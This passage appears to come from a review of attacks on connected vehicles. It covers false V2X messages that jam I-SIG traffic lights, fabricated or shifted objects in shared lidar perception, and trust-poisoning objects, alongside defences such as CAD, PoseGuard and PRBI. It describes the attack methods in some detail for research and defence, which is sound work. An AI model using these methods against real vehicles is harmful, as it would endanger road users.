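A car that ignores a suspicious message may miss a real emergency. Medam proposes that the car accept, drop or quarantine each message, or pass it to a roadside computer when the car is uncertain. The car would have 10 milliseconds to decide and the roadside computer 50, so both would finish before the next message arrives. Medam has not tested the design.

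CATS, a system for shared sensor data, separates temporary distrust from exclusion. Cars vote on senders whose reports they can check. If a sender's score falls too low, it becomes untrusted, and other cars ignore its data for driving but continue to check it. A ban requires negative votes in two separate periods. In city-scale simulations, CATS let through 230 times fewer bad messages on average than other approaches, but it blocked 4.2 times as many good ones.

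### One false car at a traffic light

False messages can also affect drivers who have no V2X equipment. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) examines I-SIG, a system developed with US government funding that adjusts traffic lights to approaching cars. I-SIG had reduced total delay by 26.6% in tests at real junctions. The researchers assumed that one parked car with valid certificates sent a false position and speed.

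In simulations with the default settings, this single car raised total delay by 68.1% on average. Traffic was then delayed more than it would have been without the system.

I-SIG plans the lights in stages. It looks for the plans that serve the most cars, then picks the one with the least delay. With the default of two stages, each direction gets only one green light in the plan, so a false car that claims it will arrive late can hold the light green while real cars wait elsewhere. This weakness came from the limited computing power of the edge device. Planning five stages reduced the delay added by the attack to 11.5%, but the roadside computers were too slow to do this. Even three stages took about three seconds, too close to the deadline of five to seven seconds.

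Faster computers would not solve the problem while many cars lack V2X, because I-SIG has to estimate where those cars are. If an equipped car reports that it has stopped far from the junction, the software assumes there is a queue in front of it, so one false message can add a whole line of nonexistent cars to the estimate.

Chen and colleagues measured this effect by filming a junction for an hour and simulating its traffic under continuous attack. The table gives the increase in total delay.

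| Cars that send messages | Two-stage planning | Five-stage planning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

The longer plan did worse when only some cars were equipped, because it could postpone the same cars repeatedly. Queues for left turns then spilled over and blocked the other lanes. In one run, after the jam began, 22% of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

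The attacker in this study could run a copy of I-SIG, whose code was public. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal* (2020) considered an attacker without a copy, who instead trained a model to imitate the system's decisions. The attacks still raised total delay by 19% and 23% in five-hour simulations. Neither study tested false messages on a working traffic light. An operator might also notice an hour-long jam and switch to fixed timings.

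Chen and colleagues suggest checking messages against sensors that the attacker doesn't control, such as the vehicle detectors already buried at many stop lines. Shen, Wan and colleagues take this approach with roadside sensors in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. A detector at the stop line can count the cars that cross it, but it can't confirm that a reported car is really waiting 200 metres back. Confirming that would take a camera or another sensor farther up the road.

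### How many cars have V2X

In 2026, usually only some vehicles on the road are equipped to exchange position messages. According to TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026), China has the most ambitious government programme, with more than 11,000 roadside units and full coverage in 20 cities. But about 4% of vehicles there had C-V2X in 2025, and fewer than 30 mass-produced models offered it. TechInsights forecasts that the share of vehicles will reach about 25% by 2030 if government requirements become stricter.

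A warning between two cars works only if both have V2X. If 4% of the cars on the road had it and cars met at random, both would have it in one of every 625 encounters. At 25%, both would have it in one of every 16.

Other regions are also at an early stage. The first US "Day One Deployment District" opened in Atlanta in 2025, according to 5GAA. Global Market Insights, a market research firm, notes that the national plan sets goals as far ahead as 2036. TechInsights (2026) finds that conflicting policies in the EU and India are slowing adoption.

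Radio technology also differs between regions. ABI Research's *New Vehicle Shipments with V2X by Technology* (2025) reports that C-V2X, the cellular standard used in China, accounted for 82% of shipments in 2025, while Europe has mostly used the older DSRC. A car with only one of these radios can't receive direct messages from cars that use the other. Until more cars have compatible equipment, a receiver will seldom have a second vehicle nearby whose messages could confirm or contradict those of the first.

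## Shared perception between vehicles, and fabricated data

A position message describes only the vehicle that sends it, so it gives no warning of a pedestrian or of an older car without a radio. In collaborative perception, vehicles share what their sensors detect, so a car waiting behind a lorry could use the view of a car on the other side. However, a dishonest sender can then send false data about other road users as well as about itself.

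### Raw data, neural features or boxes

Vehicles can share their data at three stages of processing:

- **Raw sensor data** (early fusion). Each vehicle sends its lidar points, and the receiver runs its detector on all of them together. This keeps the most detail, but *SimBEV2X* (2026) notes that it needs more bandwidth than current V2X radios have. It is also sensitive to delays and to errors in the vehicles' poses, as *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025) points out.
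- **Neural features** (intermediate fusion). Each vehicle runs the first part of a detector and sends the result, a grid of numbers that describes the scene. The receiver merges the grids and runs the rest of the detector. This usually gives the best accuracy, but the vehicles need the same first part or a way to translate between different ones.
- **Detected boxes** (late fusion). Each vehicle finishes the detection itself and sends a list of boxes with their positions, sizes and headings. Cars with different sensors and software can all use such a list. However, it leaves out weak evidence. If two cars each see too little of a cyclist to be sure, neither sends a box, even if their combined data would have been enough.

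Sharing feature grids takes far more data than sharing boxes. At four bytes per number, 50 boxes of about eight numbers each take 1.6 kilobytes. A feature grid with 140,000 cells, a size used in several of the tests below, takes 36 megabytes before compression, assuming 64 numbers per cell. Sending ten such grids a second would require almost three gigabits per second.

Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *CooperScene*, measured the capacity of real C-V2X radios between three cars and a roadside unit. They point out that accurate shared-perception methods often exchange orders of magnitude more feature data than today's C-V2X can carry for each vehicle. Compressing the data helps but adds delay, and a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second.

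### Feature sharing step by step

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, describe how feature sharing works:

1. **Encode.** Each vehicle turns its lidar scan into a grid seen from above. Every cell holds a list of numbers that describes the points there.
2. **Send.** The vehicle transmits the grid with its pose. To save bandwidth, a design called Where2comm sends only the cells that seem most useful for detection, and the receiver can ask for cells where its own view is poor.
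3. **Align.** The receiver uses the two poses to shift and rotate the grid into its own coordinates, much as a car does with a stored map, so pose errors matter here too.
4. **Merge.** For each cell, a network gives every vehicle's features *F* a weight *w* and adds them up: *merged features = w₀F₀ + w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …*
5. **Decode.** The rest of the detector turns the merged grid into boxes, each with a label and a confidence score.

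The network normally learns these weights from honest senders' data, so it can learn to rely on another vehicle's clear features where its own are weak. This is why sharing helps detect hidden objects, but a dishonest sender can exploit the same weights.

### How much sharing helps

*UrbanIng-V2X* (Chandra Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues, 2025) recorded data from two cars and several sensor poles at three junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. Lidar detectors were tested at a junction absent from the training data. A detection counted as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box was at least 0.5, meaning that the overlap was at least half of the space the two boxes covered together.

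| What the vehicles and poles share | mAP |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.3 |
| Boxes | 11.1 |
| Raw lidar points | 22.8 |
| Features (AttFuse method) | 25.5 |

Sharing features raised the score by 7.2 points, while sharing boxes lowered it by the same amount. One likely reason is that the receiver also receives every sender's false alarms and misplaced boxes. The lidars also scan at slightly different moments, so an object moving at 50 km/h can appear up to 0.7 metres out of place. An error of that size is enough to move a pedestrian's box off the pedestrian.

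The position data for the cars in this dataset was accurate to within about a centimetre, and the recordings include no measurements of radio capacity. The gain on an ordinary road could well be smaller.

### Adding and removing objects

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023; later presented at USENIX Security 2024) studies an attacker who controls one participating car with valid credentials.

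If vehicles share bounding boxes, the attacker can simply add a false one to the list. Removing a real object is much harder, because any honest car that sees it still sends its box.

When vehicles share raw data, the attacker's program places a 3D model of a car in the scene and calculates where the attacker's own laser beams would have hit it, so the false points have realistic spacing. To hide a real car, the program adds points in a shape that stops the detector from recognising it. Deleting the car's points from the attacker's data isn't enough, because other vehicles still send points for it.

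When cars share features, the attacker uses a copy of the detection model to find the changes around the target that would most raise or lower the detector's confidence. The honest cars' latest data arrive too late for this calculation, so the attacker's program prepares each change from the previous frame and finishes within the tenth of a second between two lidar scans.

The researchers tried each attack in 300 simulated scenarios.

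| What the vehicles share | Object added | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Boxes | 98.7% | 0.3% |

An attempt to add an object counted as a success if any detected box overlapped the target at all. This is a lenient standard, but the average overlap (IoU) was about 0.5, so the typical false car was fairly close to its intended place. Detection elsewhere in the scene hardly changed. An older attack on shared features produced an average of 56 false objects per frame but affected the chosen spot in only 14% to 22% of cases. That many false objects would be easy to notice.

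### Recordings from real cars

For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues drove three lidar-equipped cars through eight scenarios at Mcity, a mock town in Michigan for testing vehicles. They recorded the sensor data and radio traffic, then applied the attacks to the recordings.

In one scenario, a car turned right at a green light while the attacker waited on another road. The attack on raw data made a false car appear in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Baidu's Apollo software stopped the turning car to give way to it. The attack on features placed an obstacle directly in front of the turning car in 92% of frames.

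In another scenario, a parked car pulled out as a second car approached from behind. The attack on raw data hid the approaching car for the first 45 of 50 frames. It became visible too late, and Apollo reported a collision. The collision happened only in a replay, but the test shows that the attacks work on real lidar data.

### Comparing free and occupied space

The same study proposes a defence called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD):

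1. Each car uses its own lidar to divide the road around it into free, occupied and unknown areas.
2. It broadcasts this map, which takes about 10 kilobytes, along with the motion of each object. Receivers use the motion to correct for differences in timing.
3. The receiver looks for places that one car marks as free and another as occupied. It combines the maps without these disputed areas, except that it always keeps its own map.
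4. It then compares the combined map with the detected boxes. A box in free space may be a false object, and an occupied area without a box may be a removed one.

The whole check takes 92 milliseconds. In the right-turn scenario, the turning car could not see where the false car appeared, but another honest car could, and CAD raised an alarm 15 metres before the turning car reached that spot. In the other scenario, CAD warned 2.1 seconds before the possible collision.

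Zhang and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 91.5% with 3% false positives. Their detailed results are somewhat weaker, with detection rates of 81% to 84% for each attack on raw data or features and false-positive rates of 2.0% to 5.6%. If 3% of frames caused a false alarm, a car checking ten frames a second would get one about every three seconds. More than 80% of the false alarms were over 60 metres from any honest vehicle, so a car could ignore many of them, but the rest might still be too many for automatic braking.

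CAD needs at least one honest car that can see the falsified spot. In the simulations, which had three to five connected cars, maps from honest cars covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. Coverage would be lower on roads where few cars have V2X. Small objects are also harder to check, and false positives rose to about 14% for pedestrians.

### Moving a car by half a metre

CAD ignores small conflicts because maps from honest vehicles never match perfectly. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this tolerance. It shifts the detected position of a real car by at most half a metre in any frame, without adding or removing anything.

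In the tests, CAD's threshold was a conflict area of about 2.7 square metres. A false car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 8.1 square metres of free road, well above the threshold. If a real car of that size appears half a metre to the side of its true position, only a strip of 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 square metres conflicts with the free space, so CAD accepts it.

Checks that compare whole feature grids also miss the shift, because it changes only about 50 of 140,000 cells (less than 0.04%). LUCIA, a defence that gives each sender a trust score based on such comparisons, lowered the attacker's average score only from 0.509 to 0.494.

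A small shift matters because a driving system predicts an object's path from its recent positions. Suppose a car in the next lane is driving straight, but its reported position moves half a metre towards the victim in 0.3 seconds. The system would calculate a sideways speed of 1.7 metres per second, and a simple prediction would put the car 3.3 metres to the side two seconds later, in the victim's lane.

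The honest cars' features still show the target's true position, so the attacker has to overcome them by making its own features around the target stronger than normal. If it makes them too strong, the detector produces distorted boxes.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested the attack in a driving simulator where the victim reacted to what it detected:

- When the attack moved a neighbouring car towards the victim's lane, the victim braked unnecessarily in 9 of 12 runs. On average it lost 52% of its speed within a second.
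- When the attack moved a stopped car out of the victim's lane, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5, and in the worst case to 0.1.

In tests of the attack on recorded drives, the target's predicted path came within three metres of the victim in 19% to 50% of simulated recordings, depending on the model and the attacker's knowledge, but in only 7% to 11% of recordings from real roads. The attack also needs a suitable car near the victim. It exposes a serious weakness in the tested software, but the simulator runs probably overstate how often it would succeed in traffic.

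### Checking one object at a time

At a false-positive rate of 5%, CAD detected only 5% to 13% of these attacks on recorded drives. LUCIA and MADE, another defence that compares features, did little better than chance. The researchers therefore designed PoseGuard, which concentrates on individual objects:

1. It selects objects that could affect the car's driving if they were slightly out of place.
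2. It compares the merged detection of each one with the detection from the car's own sensors, and continues only if they differ.
3. It compares the vehicles' features in the small area around that object. The altered cells now make up a large part of the comparison, so they stand out.

PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of the attacks on simulated recordings and 49% to 53% on real ones, again at a 5% false positive rate. These figures are for the last step alone, on the assumption that the first two steps selected the right object. PoseGuard also raised an alarm in all 22 simulator runs.

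PoseGuard mainly detects the unusual strength of the attacker's features. In single-frame tests, an attacker who kept these features at normal strength still moved the box successfully in 42% to 68% of cases, and PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of these attempts. This leaves the attacker a fairly effective option that is hard to detect, although Zhang, Zhang and Mao describe it as a trade-off for the attacker.

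### Making an honest car look dishonest

All these defences treat disagreement as a sign of false data, and some also lower the trust score of the car that disagrees. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrustFlip, an attack that makes such defences distrust honest cars. The attacker places or tows an object that looks different to a lidar from different angles, so honest cars disagree about it. The attack needs no false messages and no access to any car's software.

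One version has two side panels with a gap between them. From the side, the panels look like a car. From directly behind, the laser beams pass through the gap and hit the road, so the following car detects nothing. That car truthfully leaves the object out of its data while other cars include it, so the defence flags the following car as faulty or malicious.

Other versions alter the rear of a car's body or mount a small panel behind it. The table shows how often each defence penalised the honest victim when an ordinary car was in that place, and when the most effective version of the object was there instead.

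| Defence and data | Ordinary car | Deceptive object |
|---|---|---|
| MATE, simulated | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| MATE, real roads | 27.8% | 55.2% |
| MADE, simulated | 9.9% | 52.1% |
| LUCIA, simulated | 31.7% | 39.1% |

MATE, which works with shared boxes, updates its trust scores over ten frames. A car loses trust each time it should be able to see an object but doesn't report it, so repeatedly failing to report a single object can ruin its score. Even without an attack, MATE also penalised an honest car in more than a quarter of the tests on real-road data.

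CAD flagged a conflict at the object in up to 51% of simulated frames. This figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because Liu and colleagues counted any such conflict as a success, whether or not CAD attributed it to the victim.

The attack lowered detection accuracy by up to 6.0 points. Excluding the victim from every frame would lower it by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the model. The danger is greatest where the victim is the only car that can see a part of the road.

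The physical evidence is limited. The researchers built two full-size prototypes and scanned them with a lidar on a closed road, with everything stationary. As intended, a standard detector missed both prototypes from behind but recognised each as a vehicle from the side. The prototypes were simple early shapes, and the team made the optimised shapes only as 1:35 models. Nobody has yet tested the attack on a group of moving cars that share data.

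### Small lies and honest differences

Delays in honest data can cause as much disagreement between cars as small-shift attacks do. If one car's data are a tenth of a second old, another vehicle travelling at 50 km/h appears 1.4 metres behind its current position. If that vehicle is 1.8 metres wide, the conflict covers 2.5 square metres. The half-metre shift in the earlier example created a conflict of 2.25 square metres, so tightening the limit on disagreement enough to catch it would also flag the honest delay.

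CAD corrects for such delays, but not perfectly, and real sensors add further errors. In single-frame tests with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, CAD detected 50% of attacks on simulated data but only 21.5% on data from real roads with the same fusion method. The false-positive rate was 5% in both cases. According to Zhang, Zhang and Mao, the attacks stood out less on real roads because even the unaltered maps differed considerably from one another.

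A less sensitive check avoids false accusations but misses small falsifications. ROBOSAC, a defence that largely resisted trust poisoning, compares complete lists of boxes by dividing the number of matching boxes by the number of distinct boxes across both lists. If one car detects 20 objects and another detects 19 of them, the similarity is 19/20, or 95%. ROBOSAC therefore doesn't penalise an honest car for missing one object, but it also wouldn't penalise an attacker for removing one pedestrian.

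Liu and colleagues call this a dilemma between sensitivity and attribution. A disagreement doesn't show which car is at fault, so a system can quickly mark the data about a place as unreliable but wait longer before attributing the fault to a particular car.

Their proposed remedy, TrustReflect, takes this approach. Each car runs the defence on its own data and marks doubtful areas as uncertain, and the others leave those areas out when they calculate its trust score. In simulation, this cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 29% against MATE, from 52% to 9% against MADE, and from 51% to less than 1% against CAD. An attacker could also mark an area as uncertain to avoid a penalty. The other cars would ignore its data for that area, so it could not insert false objects there, but it could withhold information about a real hazard.

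### When several senders lie

Some defences rely on most senders being honest. LUCIA, for example, assigns low trust to a car whose features differ strongly from the others'. This works against one attacker, but several attackers can make each other look normal.

Suppose five cars share data, with invented numbers for how much their data differ. The difference is 1 between two honest cars, 2 between an honest car and an attacker, and 0.5 between two attackers, because attackers change their data in similar ways. The table gives each car's average difference from the other four.

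| Number of attackers | Honest car | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

With two attackers, the honest cars are still in the majority, but their scores are almost the same as the attackers' scores. With three, the attackers look more trustworthy than the honest cars.

GLST tries to prevent this by combining three comparisons. It measures how much each car's features differ from the whole group's. It then looks more closely at areas where the receiver is uncertain but its features are strong, and checks whether the sender's pattern there resembles the receiver's. Each sender's combined score determines its weight when the receiver merges the features.

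He and colleagues tested it on simulated data against an attack called Pretend Benign, which mainly changes the areas where the receiver is unsure and leaves clearly visible objects mostly alone. Where2comm makes such an attack easier because it prioritizes sending those same areas. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 1; without an attack it was 0.91.

| Defence | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
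|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| LUCIA | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| ROBOSAC | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| GLST | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

LUCIA was slightly better against one attacker but nearly useless against two. In the two-attacker test, its trust scores averaged 0.68 for honest cars and 0.62 for attackers, much as in the invented example. GLST's scores averaged 0.32 for honest cars and 0.02 for attackers.

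The attackers in this test worked independently, so a coordinated group might do more damage. Oddly, ROBOSAC did better against two attackers than against one, and the study doesn't explain why. It also doesn't report how well the receiver would have done alone, so the scores don't show whether sharing was still worthwhile with four attackers.

### When the car's own view may be false

GLST keeps the receiver's own features from being treated as untrustworthy, and CAD, ROBOSAC and PoseGuard also rely on the receiver's own view. Relying on that view is reasonable against a dishonest sender, but an attacker could also falsify the receiver's lidar data by firing a laser at the sensor.

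Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, therefore trust no particular vehicle. Their method, PRBI, compares each new result with the last accepted one, because traffic changes little from one frame to the next. Using ROBOSAC's similarity measure, they found that similarity between successive frames was about 0.8 in normal driving and rarely above 0.3 under attack.

When the similarity drops, PRBI looks for the attackers:

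1. It divides the cars, including the receiver, into two groups and merges the data of each group separately.
2. It compares both results with the last accepted frame. If a group's result is similar enough, every car in it gets a point.
3. It estimates the number of attackers from the share of successful checks. If *k* cars are attackers and the groups are random, a group contains none of them with a probability of about 1 in 2ᵏ. A success rate of one in four therefore suggests two attackers.
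4. It puts the most suspicious cars in one group for the next frame, and repeats the process until the estimate settles. Cars that never earn a point are the likely attackers.

With five cars, PRBI found every attacker, even when four of the five were malicious, and wrongly flagged at most 6% of honest cars. It needed 2.5 group checks per frame on average, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. In one typical test, average precision was 80.7% without an attack, 17.0% with two attackers, and 68.9% with two attackers and PRBI. A car on its own scored 56.4%, so sharing still helped when PRBI was used.

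The estimate took much longer to settle in larger groups, about 100 frames with 15 cars and up to 500 with 20. At ten frames a second, 500 frames would be 50 seconds.

PRBI still assumes that the first frame is correct and that at least one car is honest. The attacks used to test it disrupted whole scenes. A half-metre shift of one car would barely change the similarity between frames, so PRBI would probably miss it.

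| Defence | What it relies on | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| LUCIA | Agreement among senders | Two or more similar attackers |
| CAD | The receiver's own map, plus an honest view of the spot | Small shifts, or objects that look different from different angles |
| ROBOSAC | The receiver's own list of detections | A false report about a single object |
| PoseGuard | The receiver's own detection of the object | Altered features of normal strength |
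| GLST | The receiver's own features, plus agreement among senders | A falsified view of its own |
| PRBI | A correct first frame and one honest car | Probably changes too small to affect the whole scene |

Some of these weaknesses are inferred from how the defences work. Combining defences could cover some of the gaps, but each extra check adds false alarms and computing time.

Another option is to limit what shared data can change. If a car's own sensors clearly detect an object, the car could reject data from other vehicles that would remove or move it. If only another vehicle reports an object, the car could slow down and wait for confirmation instead of braking hard. This would block many attempts to remove or slightly move objects near the car, although false objects in its blind spots could still slow it down. The car would also lose some corrections of its own mistakes from honest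 senders. Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider a similar rule, which would discard remote data where the car's own sensors are good enough, but they note that nobody has found a reliable way to do this without missing hidden objects.
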